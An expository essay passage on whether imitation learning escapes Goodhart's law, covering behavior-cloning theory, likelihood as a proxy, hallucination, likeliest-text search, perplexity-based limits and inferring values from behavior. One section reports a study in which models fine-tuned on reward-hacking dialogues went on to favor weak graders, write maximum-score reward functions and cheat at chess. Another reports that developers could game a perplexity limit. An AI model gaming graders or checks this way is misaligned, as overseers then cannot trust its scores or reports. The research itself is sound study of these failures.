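Too little data causes trouble even in the simplest cases. In 100 answers, the clerk has a 37% chance of never fabricating. If that happens, the model that best fits those answers gives fabrication a probability of zero, which makes KL(clerk ‖ clone) infinite even though the two differ in only 1% of their answers. Chen and colleagues use a similar example to show that KL divergence can overstate a practical difference. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) uses a simple remedy, adding one imaginary observation of each action to the record. With three kinds of answer and no observed fabrications, the clone would then fabricate 1 time in 103. The paper also proves that, under suitable assumptions, KL(demonstrator ‖ clone) over a whole task falls roughly in proportion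 to the number of demonstrations.

### How errors grow over long tasks

For years, the standard theory of behavior cloning gave only weak guarantees for long tasks, because one early mistake can cause errors at every later step. In the worst case, total error grows with the square of the number of steps, so a task twice as long needs four times as many demonstrations for the same total error.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that this picture depends on the loss. The older analysis counted wrong actions. Foster and colleagues use log loss and treat each complete demonstration as a single draw from a distribution over demonstrations. Minimizing the loss at every step is then maximum likelihood for the whole task. If the demonstrator is one of N candidate policies and there are n demonstrations, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

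D² ≤ 2 ln(N/δ) / n.

Here D² is the squared Hellinger distance, found by taking the square root of every probability and adding up the squared differences between the demonstrator's values and the clone's. The length of the task doesn't appear in the formula.

Suppose engineers have 10,000 of the clerk's conversations and a million candidate policies, including the clerk's own. With 99% confidence, D² is at most 0.0037, whether a conversation has 5 turns or 500. An event that occurs in 1% of the clerk's conversations will then occur in at most about 2.6% of the clone's, and one that never occurs in the clerk's will occur in at most 0.37%. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, add that for any measure of quality between 0 and 1, the clone's average is at most D (here 0.061) below the demonstrator's. The measure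 can be a goal nobody has written down. This result is probably the best formal support for the claim that a good clone preserves what a proxy leaves out.

A fixed tendency to err at every step compounds over a long task, but it also shows up at every step of every demonstration, so it is easier to detect during training. This holds when the model uses the same parameters throughout the task, as language models do. If the model has to learn a separate rule for each step, the number of candidate policies grows with the length of the task and much of the benefit disappears.

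The guarantee is also weaker for people than for perfectly consistent demonstrators. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, doubling the number of demonstrations halves the bound on the clone's shortfall in reward. If the demonstrator's choices vary, halving the bound can take four times as many demonstrations. Foster and colleagues prove that when every step has its own reward, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with the square of the task's length.

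Their experiments broadly agree with the theory. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the clone's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task, and in the game it shrank slightly. Results for generating text were similar but less clear. The demonstrators in the walking task and the game were policies trained by reinforcement learning, not people. The formula is also of little use for very large networks. For one simple family of policies with d adjustable parameters, D² is at most roughly d/n, which is uninformative when there are more parameters than demonstrations.

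Later work has found limits to these results. Rohatgi and colleagues show that if no candidate matches the demonstrator exactly, the clone's squared distance can grow in proportion to the length of the task, and that no other loss that adds up errors step by step avoids this in general. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) and *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) both report that log-loss guarantees also fail for consistent demonstrators when actions are continuous. For example, two drivers whose steering angles always differ by a thousandth of a degree never take the same action, so the Hellinger distance between them is as large as it can be. Text doesn't have this problem because tokens are discrete.

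Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, consider a demonstrator who occasionally slips. Behavior cloning learns the slips too, as the identity implies. If the demonstrator slips at 1% of steps, fewer than 1 in 150 demonstrations of a 500-step task will contain no slips. They prove that the data needed to learn to perform as well as the demonstrator would without slips can grow exponentially with the length of the task. It grows only polynomially if the learner can ask the same imperfect demonstrator what to do in the situations the learner reaches. In tests on modular addition and grade-school math problems, this interactive approach did much better than cloning when the demonstrator was noisy.

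## The objection that likelihood is itself a proxy

Engineers minimize log loss because they want a model that behaves like the demonstrator, not because low loss matters in itself, so critics call likelihood a proxy like any other. The loss is lowest when the model matches the demonstrator exactly, but real models never do. Critics have argued that such a model goes wrong because it can't do what the demonstrator did, lacks information the demonstrator had, or needs abilities for prediction that the demonstrator never had.

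### When the machine can't do what the person did

Christiano's main argument against mimicry, on Arbital, concerns a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about three seconds. In the other 5%, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in nearly the same way as the person. We would like it to stack them slowly every time.

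Suppose the robot fails with probability f and otherwise stacks slowly. Failure is the only thing that both the robot and the person ever do, so the chance that they do the same thing in a trial is 0.05f. This is highest when the robot always fails (f = 1).

| How often the robot fails | Chance of matching the person | Log loss on the person's failures (nats) | KL(robot ‖ person) (nats) | Piles stacked |
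|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | Infinite | Infinite | 100% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 3.0 | Infinite | 95% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 0.69 | Infinite | 50% |
| 100% | 5% | 0 | 3.0 | 0% |

KL(robot ‖ person) is infinite if the robot ever stacks slowly, because the person never does. If the robot always fails, the divergence is ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0 nats. The robot scores as most similar to the person on all three measures when it never stacks anything.

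Ordinary log loss corresponds to the other order, KL(person ‖ robot), which is infinite in every row because the robot can never stack quickly. It therefore doesn't favor failure, but it can't distinguish between the rows either. Likelihood favors failing every time only if engineers leave out the trials that the robot cannot reproduce and score the robot on the rest, which is a natural thing to try.

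Christiano adds that the robot is hardest to tell apart from the person when it always fails. This depends on the test. If a judge watches one trial and must name who performed it, the best judge is right 97.5% of the time whether the robot fails in 5% of trials or in all of them. If the judge instead gives probabilities and is scored by log loss, always failing does make the robot harder to identify. The judge's lowest expected loss is 0.10 nats when the robot always fails and 0.03 nats when it fails in 5% of trials.

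This is a real Goodhart effect, since a robot that starts out stacking slowly and then optimizes its similarity to the person will stop stacking. It happens because the robot cannot take the person's usual action, which breaks the assumption that some setting of the model can reproduce the person's behavior.

### Demonstrations that a machine can copy

One response is to reward the robot for results, or for how well a rater thinks it carried out the intended action. Christiano considers this sensible, but it brings back an objective the robot could exploit. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* suggests changing the demonstrations instead, so that the person does the task in a way the robot can imitate.

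The proposal is a game between Hugh, a human; Arthur, the AI in training; and Eva, an AI judge. Hugh and Arthur both attempt the task, and Eva guesses who made each attempt. Hugh must complete the task while trying to pass for Arthur. Arthur has no information about the task's purpose and only tries to pass for Hugh.

In the block example, Eva would quickly learn that three-second stacks come from Hugh, so Hugh would slow down to ten seconds. Arthur's best way to pass for Hugh is then to stack slowly too, because a collapsed pile would give Arthur away. The robot ends up stacking blocks as we wanted, although nobody rewarded it for doing so. Only Hugh chooses actions for their results in the world, so a carefully engineered catastrophe seems less likely under this proposal.

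The method can teach Arthur a behavior only if he and Hugh can both perform it so similarly that Eva cannot tell them apart. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, Arthur never learns to move. Hugh also has to understand Eva's judgments well enough to adapt to them. Arthur is still optimizing against a learned judge, so if Eva is weak at recognizing failure, she is a proxy that he could fool.

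Playing the game for every decision would take too much human labor, so the proposal has Arthur act alone most of the time, with occasional checks. In a check, the system pauses before acting, Hugh chooses an action without seeing Arthur's, and Eva tries to tell the two apart. Arthur gains a point if Eva is wrong and loses one if she is right.

### When the model doesn't know what the person knew

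A language model can produce any text that a person can type, so it rarely faces the robot's problem as starkly. More often, it lacks information. Suppose the support clerk reads delivery times off a screen, while the clone sees only the customer's question. Deliveries take from one to ten days, with each number of days equally likely, and the clerk always gives the right answer. One clone picks a number of days at random. Another answers "I don't know" 90% of the time and picks a number at random the other 10%.

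| Clone | Probability given to the clerk's answer | Log loss (nats) | Customers told a wrong time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | 10% | 2.3 | 90% |
| Usually admits ignorance | 1% | 4.6 | 9% |

Log loss favors the clone that misleads nine customers in ten. The clerk never told a customer "I don't know", so any probability the clone gives to that answer increases its loss. A clone that ruled out nine of the ten delivery times would incur an infinite loss whenever one of those nine was right. It is therefore safest for an uncertain model to spread its probability over everything the clerk might have said, but sampling from that distribution produces false statements the clerk would never have made.

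Similar reasoning partly explains why language models hallucinate, or state falsehoods fluently. Kalai and Vempala (2023) show in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model that predicts text well should hallucinate even if its training data contains no factual errors. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which a model can't infer from patterns in the data.

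*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues, for example, that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The argument uses the Good–Turing estimate, a statistical rule based on the idea that if many things in a sample turn up only once, many others probably didn't turn up at all. If a fifth of the butterflies a naturalist has caught are the only ones of their species in the collection, the naturalist should expect roughly one in five of the next butterflies to be a new species. Similarly, a large share of birthdays that appear only once suggests that the model has never seen many of the birthdays it will have to state.

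The 2025 paper extends the argument beyond arbitrary facts by relating generation to classification. Any language model can be used to sort responses into valid ones and errors, for instance by accepting those it gives a high enough probability. If it sorts badly, it must be giving substantial probability to errors, so it will sometimes produce them. This explains why models seldom misspell words but often get birthdays wrong. A model can learn spelling patterns from other examples, but it can't work out one person's birthday from another's.

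Developers often train models further after pretraining to reduce hallucination. Kalai and Vempala note that this tends to make the models less calibrated, so their probabilities match real frequencies less closely. Training a clone to say "I don't know" makes it a better source of information, even though it then matches the clerk's transcripts less closely.

Log loss is an imperfect way to find even the closest available copy of the demonstrator. Its errors grow over long texts, and Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this growth is avoidable in principle, even when no available model fits the demonstrator exactly. Some of the error therefore comes from the training method rather than the limits of the models. Changes to next-token prediction can recover part of the lost quality, but there is a limit to how much any efficient algorithm can recover. The critics are therefore right that likelihood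 is a convenient substitute for closeness to the demonstrator.

### Predictors and imitators

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, makes a different objection in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He argues that predicting a text can take far more ability than writing it. For example, a person can write down a number followed by its prime factors by multiplying two primes, but a model predicting the factors has to factor the number.

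Ordinary writing poses similar problems. Researchers learn their results by running an experiment, but a model that predicts the results section of their paper must work them out in advance. A writer may spend an hour on a few lines that the model has to predict immediately. Predicting human mistakes also takes skill, and an actress who knows someone well enough to play all their errors correctly need not be error-prone herself. Yudkowsky concludes that log loss can keep rewarding improvement long after a model surpasses the people it learned from, and that such a model would probably not think as they do.

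The objection matters less for the Goodhart argument than it first appears. A perfect predictor that samples from its own predictions makes human mistakes as often as humans do, however much ability it needed to predict them. The danger is that abilities beyond those it imitates might show up in situations unlike the training data, or when someone uses it for a purpose other than sampling. Training might also give it goals of its own, which is a separate problem.

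In a reply posted under his name in the comments, Christiano accepted that these models are predictors and that in the limit they would become much smarter than humans. But he asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or by means of predicting it, which the loss function alone can't settle. One could compare two ways of forecasting how a news story will turn out. The model could predict the outcome directly, or it could predict what a person would write while reasoning about the story step by step. If the second works better, some of the model's ability comes from copying human steps of thought. Christiano thought that each method was better in some respects, and that copying human reasoning was the most useful approach for most economically important tasks.

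Christiano also doubted that much follows from the difficulty of perfect prediction. If players of rock paper scissors could see their opponent's move in advance, but only encrypted, perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which may be harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. Yet a program that won a third of its games would be unremarkable.

Another commenter, Jan Kulveit, pointed out that human brains also spend much of their effort predicting their sensory inputs, and that this task has no upper limit either. What a system learns depends on how it divides its limited resources. The simplest way to predict someone's systematic errors may be to copy the process that causes them, while their random errors are hardly worth trying to predict. On this view, a limited predictor might think in fairly human ways.

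One commenter in the thread also argued that a chess model trained only on human games would play like a human and lose badly to a chess engine. Another replied that if the game records named the winner before listing the moves, a user could ask for a game that White wins and might get superhuman play. This would no longer be pure imitation, because the user would be selecting for an outcome. If White wins a fraction p of the recorded games, asking a perfect predictor for a White win makes each game at most 1/p times as likely as it was before. The same limit applies to a quantilizer that keeps the top fraction p.

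Christiano's reply is persuasive for the models of 2023, which were far from the limit. It gets weaker as models approach that limit, and their progress has sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that the log of perplexity for OpenAI's pretrained models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then. OpenAI measured this on code from its own codebase, so progress on ordinary prose may differ. The figures don't show whether the newer models reason more or less like people.

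### Whether a lower loss can mean a worse copy

An imperfect measure produces a Goodhart effect only if optimizing it breaks its link to the goal. Likelihood therefore has this problem only if lowering the loss can make a model a worse imitator. This certainly happens when the loss is measured on the model's training data.

Suppose each question in the clerk's record appears once, and a clone memorizes the answers. It assigns 99.8% probability to the kind of answer the clerk gave and 0.1% to each of the other two kinds. Its loss on the record is 0.002 nats per answer, far below the 0.358-nat entropy of the clerk's choices. But if customers ask the same questions again, the clerk will give a different kind of answer about 18% of the time, and the clone's loss on each of those answers will be 6.9 nats. Its expected loss on new answers is therefore about 1.26 nats. A clone that had learned the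 90%, 9% and 1% frequencies instead would average 0.358 nats on both the record and the new answers.

This is overfitting, and it is a Goodhart effect because lowering the loss on the record eventually raises the loss on new behavior. The memorizing clone would still fabricate in about 1% of its answers overall, but it would do so almost every time on the questions where the clerk once fabricated and almost never on the others.

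The usual safeguard is to measure the loss on held-out data, which is kept out of training, and to stop training when that loss begins to rise. A held-out set becomes less reliable if engineers use it to choose among a great many models, because the chosen model will have done well on those particular examples partly by luck. A fresh held-out set solves this problem.

With unlimited fresh data, a lower loss always means a smaller KL(demonstrator ‖ model), but a clone can improve on this proxy and still give customers worse information. A clone that goes from almost never fabricating to fabricating 5% of the time can lower its loss, even though it now fabricates five times as often as the clerk. The delivery clone also lowers its loss when it stops admitting ignorance and starts guessing.

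By Pinsker's inequality, if KL(demonstrator ‖ model) is d, the demonstrator's and the model's probabilities of any event differ by at most √(d/2), which is one percentage point when d is 0.0002 nats. This limit tightens as training reduces d. The gap for a particular event can still grow for a while, but it must eventually shrink if d keeps falling toward zero.

Defenders of imitation can therefore reply that the optimum of this proxy is the target itself. A model that gets better at minimizing log loss gets closer to the clerk, rather than further from what the company wants, as happens when it gets better at optimizing the support company's grader.

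The reply works well against errors that more data or a larger model would remove. It does not help with the block-stacking robot, which can't reach the target, or the delivery clone, which can't see the screen. However well engineers train the clone, its loss stays at least 2.3 nats above the clerk's, a gap large enough to make the √(d/2) limit useless. Better optimization won't fix either case. The clone needs to see the screen, and the person demonstrating for the robot needs to stack more slowly.

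### Searching for the likeliest text

A pure imitator samples from its predictions. Some systems instead search for the model's most probable output. This uses likelihood as a score for choosing outputs, and the Goodhart effects can be striking.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built a search that could find a neural translation model's most probable translation of a sentence. For more than half of the sentences, that translation was empty. Beam search, the standard approximate method, usually produced sensible translations only because it failed to find the most probable one.

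Suppose a good translation has 20 tokens and the model gives each one a 70% chance, so the whole translation has a probability of 0.7^20, or about 0.08%. If the model mistakenly gives a 0.1% chance to stopping before the first word, the empty translation is more likely than the good one. A search for the most likely output could then return the empty translation every time, while sampling would return it once in a thousand sentences. Correcting the mistake would lower the loss by only about 0.001 nats per sentence.

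In open-ended writing, choosing the most likely text can produce repetition. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2019) compares ways of generating continuations with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. When GPT-2 always took the most likely next token, about 74% of its continuations fell into repetitive loops, compared with less than 1% of human ones. Its perplexity was about 1.5 on text from beam search, which looks for high-probability sequences, and about 12 on human text, meaning that it assigned much higher probability to the degenerate text.

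Part of the problem would remain even with a perfect model. The clerk is candid 90% of the time, so if each answer is independent of the last, the most likely series of 100 answers is candid throughout. The clerk would produce that series only about once in 38,000 attempts. The most likely output can be atypical because there are so many typical outputs that each one is less likely. Here the most likely series is better than the clerk's usual work, but if the clerk were usually vague, the most likely series would be vague throughout.

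Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that even when a model fits its training data perfectly, a tiny amount of repetitive or empty text in that data is enough to make its likeliest output degenerate. They still found degenerate likeliest outputs in LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model. When they searched only among outputs of a given length, the results were more fluent and stayed closer to the topic. Taking the likeliest token also works reasonably well for tasks with one right answer, where the most probable output and a typical one are nearly the same.

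In Holtzman's experiment, text sampled from GPT-2 without modification tended to lose coherence. GPT-2's perplexity on these samples was about 23, almost twice its perplexity on human text. We should expect this from a model that assigns some probability to things no person would write. Holtzman and colleagues proposed sampling only from the most likely tokens that together make up, for example, 95% of the probability at each step, which lowered the perplexity to about 13, close to the human figure. Selecting slightly for likelihood made the text more human, while searching for the most likely text made it much less so.

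### Perplexity as a limit on AI development

In late 2026, AI developers began to argue about using perplexity as a different kind of target, as a basis for limits. Pachocki proposed that they agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool, but warned that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

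Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, argue that developers could game a limit on how low a model's perplexity may go. For example, a developer could build an extremely capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, so it would stay within the limit. An auditor would notice that trick, but a developer might change the training data, the tokenization or the training objective in ways that are harder to judge. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as part of a broader agreement, preferably with auditors who can inspect the training methods and try to bring out hidden abilities.

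Perplexity can also fail to reflect real progress even when nobody is cheating. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan compared OpenAI models using Anthropic's version of an index combining many capability tests. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, about 0.90, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.88, but scored only 137. A strict enough limit on how low the loss could go would have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

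*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found a similar pattern in open-weight reasoning models. Among models with equal perplexity before later training, capability scores rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov, who wrote the paper, cautions that this may not hold for the leading companies' closed models, especially if a limit on perplexity left developers with no other way to improve.

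This is good evidence that perplexity is an unreliable measure of capability, but not that it is a bad measure of imitation. A model that never writes Z is a poor copy of people who do, and its infinite perplexity accurately reflects that. The gains from GPT-4o to o3 came largely from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss was never meant to measure. A limit on perplexity alone could lead developers to rely less on imitation. Faisal reports Kaplan's concern that companies would respond by building smaller pretrained models and then optimizing them more heavily, and possibly less safely.

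## The objection that human behavior is a flawed guide to human values

A perfect copy of a person does whatever the person does, and people often act from error, weakness, habit or bad incentives. Critics conclude that behavior is only a proxy for what people value, so an imitator with the lowest possible loss has matched the wrong thing. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg et al. (2023) describe the general problem that designers want to know something about a person's mind, such as a preference or an expert judgment, but have data only on what the person did. More data improves predictions of behavior without closing that gap. Kleinberg et al. looked for cases where behavior plainly reflects what is in someone's mind but struggled to find any.

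Human behavior departs from human values when people make mistakes, do things they would disown on reflection, or game a measure that someone else applies to them. Of these, only gaming a measure involves Goodhart's law from the start.

### Mistakes

Developers of software that reads X-rays usually train it on radiologists' diagnoses, because they rarely know the patient's actual condition. Kleinberg et al. cite evidence that radiologists' errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the start. Suppose a radiologist misreads 4% of X-rays when fresh and 5% when tired, and reads equal numbers in each state. A model trained to copy the radiologist's diagnoses, without data on how long the radiologist had been working, will misread about 4.5% at every hour.

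If the records include the hours worked, engineers can easily correct this fault by training the clone to use them and then always running it as though the shift had just begun. But Kleinberg et al. know of no medical algorithm that accounts for fatigue, and developers typically don't collect the hours. Somebody also has to notice a fault before they can correct for it this way. Baseball umpires call a strike zone that is shorter and wider than the rectangle in the rule book, and a robot umpire trained on their calls would call the same zone.

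### Actions people would disown

Kleinberg et al. also imagine a smart pantry that watches what its owner eats and orders food to match. The owner can't resist Doritos, so they have always bought small bags. The pantry detects how fast the Doritos disappear and starts ordering large bags, and the owner eats far more than they want to.

The pantry, though, treats eating as a measure of preference and chooses purchases to suit that measure, so it isn't a pure imitator. A system that copied the owner's shopping would have kept buying small bags, because the owner exercised restraint when shopping. Copying can preserve the ways people manage their weaknesses, as long as it includes the decisions where they do so.

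Sometimes the behavior lacks such restraint. An audit of Facebook found that its Feed, which ranks friends' posts by predicted engagement, ranked posts by friends of another race lower, even after the researchers controlled for the user's interest in the content. Users said they valued both groups' posts about equally. A second audit found the same pattern between Hindus and Muslims in India. Facebook's friend suggestions did not show this bias, probably because people choose friends more deliberately than they click on posts. A system that faithfully copied users' clicks would also copy the bias. Ranking adds to the harm because many people read only the first few posts, so they may never see posts from a friend who is ranked lower.

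### Demonstrators who game a measure

People write headlines to attract clicks and reports to satisfy auditors. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025), which studies further training on posts from Twitter/X, describes the platform as full of viral templates and attention-seeking language, with algorithms that amplify whatever engages readers. It also notes that text by ordinary web users can make up a meaningful share of documented pretraining data.

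Suppose the support company starts paying its clerks a bonus based on the automated grader's score. After a year, the clerks no longer give vague answers, and they fabricate 10% of the time instead of 1%. Selecting the top 10% of their old answers by the grader's score would have produced the same frequencies. This is a Goodhart effect that happened entirely among people. A clone trained on the new transcripts is at zero distance from the clerks it copies, and it also fabricates 10% of the time.

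If the company drops the bonus, the clerks may return to their old habits, but the clone will keep fabricating at the higher rate until somebody retrains it.

Copying can even teach a model to game measures in general. In *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, Mia Taylor, James Chua and colleagues fine-tuned several language models to imitate 1,073 short dialogues in which a user sets a task and explains how they will grade the answer, and the assistant gives a poor answer that scores well. The trained models also exploited measures that the dialogues didn't include. They preferred graders who knew less, and when asked to write their own reward functions, they wrote ones that gave the maximum score. One model tried to cheat in 94% of its chess games.

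These demonstrations came from GPT-4o rather than people, and gaming is far rarer in ordinary human text. But the gaming still spread to other situations when Taylor and colleagues mixed the dialogues with a much larger number of honest ones. The demonstrators' rate of gaming therefore reliably predicts a clone's rate only in situations like those in the data.

### What a predictor learns

Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, discusses Codex, an early OpenAI model that learned to predict code. A programmer types the start of a program, Codex predicts the rest, and the programmer treats the prediction as a solution. This process doesn't optimize any measure of code quality. Training did minimize prediction error, but it could do so only by adjusting the model to fit text, not by changing the world to make code easier to predict.

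Steiner accepts that Codex defeats Goodhart's law, but finds it a little too simple to say it does so because it isn't an agent that chooses actions for their effects. To predict good code, a model may have to work out what different lines would do and choose among them accordingly. In that sense Codex has learned human values about code, but those values are inseparably mixed with people's biases, habits and rules of thumb.

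For example, a programmer may leave out a check for bad input because they like short code, forgot the check, or were in a hurry. Predicting the omission requires only knowing how often programmers leave the check out, but anyone who wants to keep the taste for short code without the forgetfulness has to tell the two apart.

### Why behavior alone cannot reveal values

The main alternative to copying people is to infer what they want and have a machine pursue it. In the inference step, called inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm looks for a reward function (a rule that scores actions or outcomes) that would explain what people did. The machine could then pursue the same ends without repeating their mistakes.

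An algorithm that infers rewards from actions needs a model of how people turn wants into actions. Most researchers assume noisy rationality, in which people choose better options more often than worse ones. Steinhardt and Evans give an example of how this can go wrong. Alice has nine days to write a paper that she cares about, and she puts it off until the last day. After six days, an algorithm that assumes noisy rationality is very confident that the paper doesn't matter to her, while one that allows for procrastination never becomes confident of this.

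A model can predict human behavior accurately and still be wrong about human values. If someone does dull work for 99 days to achieve something important on the hundredth, a model in which they enjoy dull work will predict their behavior correctly 99% of the time.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the problem is deeper than a shortage of data. They divide a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behavior and contains all the person's biases. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner connects the two, even if it does so by ignoring the reward. Suppose a clerk always answers candidly in the morning and vaguely when tired. All of these explanations fit perfectly:

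| How the clerk chooses | What the clerk values | What a machine with those values would do |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the best action | Candor in the morning, vagueness when tired | Copy the clerk |
| Always takes the worst action | The opposite of what the clerk does | Avoid whatever the clerk would do |
| Follows a fixed routine | Nothing | Anything at all |
| Takes the best action unless tired | Candor | Answer candidly all day |

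Most people would say that tiredness explains the vague answers. Watching the clerk for longer can't confirm this, because every explanation in the table predicts the same behavior forever. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either. Adding "and this is exactly what the clerk wants" to a full description of the clerk's behavior takes only a little more code, whereas a realistic account has to specify many biases and the strength of each. Reversing both the planner and the reward also gives an explanation that is about as simple but has the opposite values.

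Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the algorithm needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that it cannot learn them from observation alone. People can infer one another's wishes because they already share such assumptions.

This ambiguity is not a problem for an imitator. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post on the result, points out that when two scientific theories make identical predictions, it makes no practical difference which one we use. An imitator only has to predict the clerk, so it can use any explanation in the table, but a machine that acts on the clerk's values needs the right one.

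Christiano reaches much the same conclusion by imagining a complete table of what a person would do in every situation. Even with this table, he thinks finding a reasonable account of what the person wants is an open problem. A perfectly accurate model of the person gets us to mimicry "and no farther". To do better, designers must say which parts of the behavior are mistakes, and Christiano doubts that this is any easier than writing down a complete model of human behavior.

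### What happens to errors under each approach

In the standard version of noisy rationality, the probability of an answer is proportional to e raised to its reward. The most common answer therefore gets the highest inferred reward, and a machine that maximizes this reward gives that answer every time. Suppose again that a candid answer is really worth 8 points, a vague one 2, and a fabrication −20. Here is how copying and maximizing compare for three clerks.

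| Candid / vague / fabricated | True value of a copy | Answer the maximizer always gives | True value of the maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 9% / 1% | 7.18 | Candid | 8 |
| 39% / 60% / 1% | 4.12 | Vague | 2 |
| 45% / 5% / 50% | −6.3 | Fabricated | −20 |

Maximizing eliminates the good clerk's occasional lapses, but it repeats the other clerks' most common faults in every case. A copy commits each fault as often as the clerk it imitates.

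The damage is limited here because there are only three possible answers. In open-ended work, a maximizer can search among actions that nobody has demonstrated, where no evidence supports the inferred rewards. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves that if a reward function omits some of what people care about, and optimizing it settles on a final state, the omitted things end up at their minimum. This is why beauty fell to zero in Neth's example.

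How bad this gets in practice depends on how far a small error in the model of the person can distort the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, have a result for each side. They prove that a model can be as close as you like to the real person and still lead to a badly wrong reward. But their construction is contrived, since it puts the person's bias at exactly the actions that appear in the data. Under a milder assumption, roughly that raising the reward for something never makes a person choose it less, the expected squared error in the reward's parameters is at most

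(2/c) × KL(person ‖ model),

where c is larger when behavior depends more sharply on the reward. Halving the divergence halves the bound. Their experiments, some of which used real human play in a lunar landing game, also found that small modeling errors did not cause large reward errors.

This is a reason for hope, but the KL divergence in the formula compares the person with the model at the true reward. A designer who doesn't know the true reward can't measure that divergence. Designers of an imitator can at least check its predictions against what people do next. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, think nobody will ever fully remove ambiguity and modeling error from this kind of inference, except possibly in very narrow domains.

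### The case for trying to correct the fault

Defenders of value learning can reply that a pure imitator will not correct the fault, however much data it has. A value learner might do better, and human error can help it. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that, in three test domains, irrational behavior varied more with the person's reward than rational behavior did, so a machine with the right model of the irrationality could learn more about the reward from irrational behavior. A machine with the wrong model could infer the reward so poorly that it would have done better to ignore the behavior and keep its initial guess.

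Partial corrections already work. People tend to click the top search results even when better ones are lower down. Researchers measured this habit with eye-tracking studies, and engineers then corrected for it in their rankings. Kleinberg et al. suggest comparing hasty actions, such as clicks, with more deliberate ones, such as reading an article to the end, and asking small samples of users what they want. These methods use extra evidence and an assumption about which evidence to trust, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

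It may be easier to improve the demonstrations than to infer the values behind them. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) proposes using algorithms as thought partners to help people toward a state in which, on reflection, their choices and principles agree. People who made decisions this way would give an imitator better decisions to copy, and the imitator would still not have to guess at their values.

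### Whether the gap is a Goodhart effect

When a model copies people's mistakes or actions they disown, these faults don't fit Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of a Goodhart effect. People had them before anyone trained a model, so optimizing a proxy didn't cause them. They make more sense as a separate drawback of imitation, which can be large if the people are bad at the task.

This division assumes that people have definite values that their behavior falls short of. Steiner doubts that they do, because several different accounts of what a person wants may fit equally well and all be acceptable. He would say that part of the problem is that a machine interprets people in ways they would object to.

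Gamed demonstrations contain a Goodhart effect, which the clone reproduces without adding any optimization pressure. The argument for imitation still holds, because it was only about pressure from the imitator, but customers still receive fabrications 10% of the time. Training the clone longer on the same transcripts won't change that, so the company needs transcripts from before the bonus.

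## Regressional, extremal and causal effects in a pure imitator

A pure imitator copies Goodhart effects from people and might also produce some of its own, depending on the variant of Goodhart's law.

### Regressional effects

Suppose each action has a proxy score U = V + X, where V is its true value and X is noise. V and X are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The demonstrator ignores U, so the average X of the demonstrator's actions is 0.

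Suppose a selector draws 16 of these actions and keeps the one with the highest U. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77. U has a standard deviation of √2, so the winner's U averages about 2.50. V and X contribute equally to U, so each averages about 1.25 for the winner, and U exceeds the true value V by about 1.25 on average.

A pure imitator draws one action and takes it, whatever its score. About one action in six has an X above 1, but as many have an X below −1, and the average X is 0. Pure imitation therefore has no regressional effect.

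This is a weak reason to prefer imitation, because the imitator's average V is also 0, while the selector's is 1.25. When the noise is this light-tailed, selection is worthwhile even though the winning score overstates V. The argument for imitation is stronger when the noise has a heavy tail, since hard selection then gains little V and may even lose some.

If the demonstrator had already picked the best of 16 by U, the recorded actions would have an average X of 1.25, and so would the clone's actions. The clone would therefore have the same regressional effect as the demonstrator.

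### Extremal effects and search

Garrabrant illustrates extremal effects with a normal distribution with its edges cut off. U and V are correlated, but only options with U² + V² below some limit are possible. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the limit is 9. No option can have a U of 3 or more, and an option with U close to 3 must have V close to 0.

| U of the chosen option | Share of options with at least this U | Average V at this U |
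|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 7 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1 in 85 | 1.44 |
| 2.5 | 1 in 1,800 | 1.28 |
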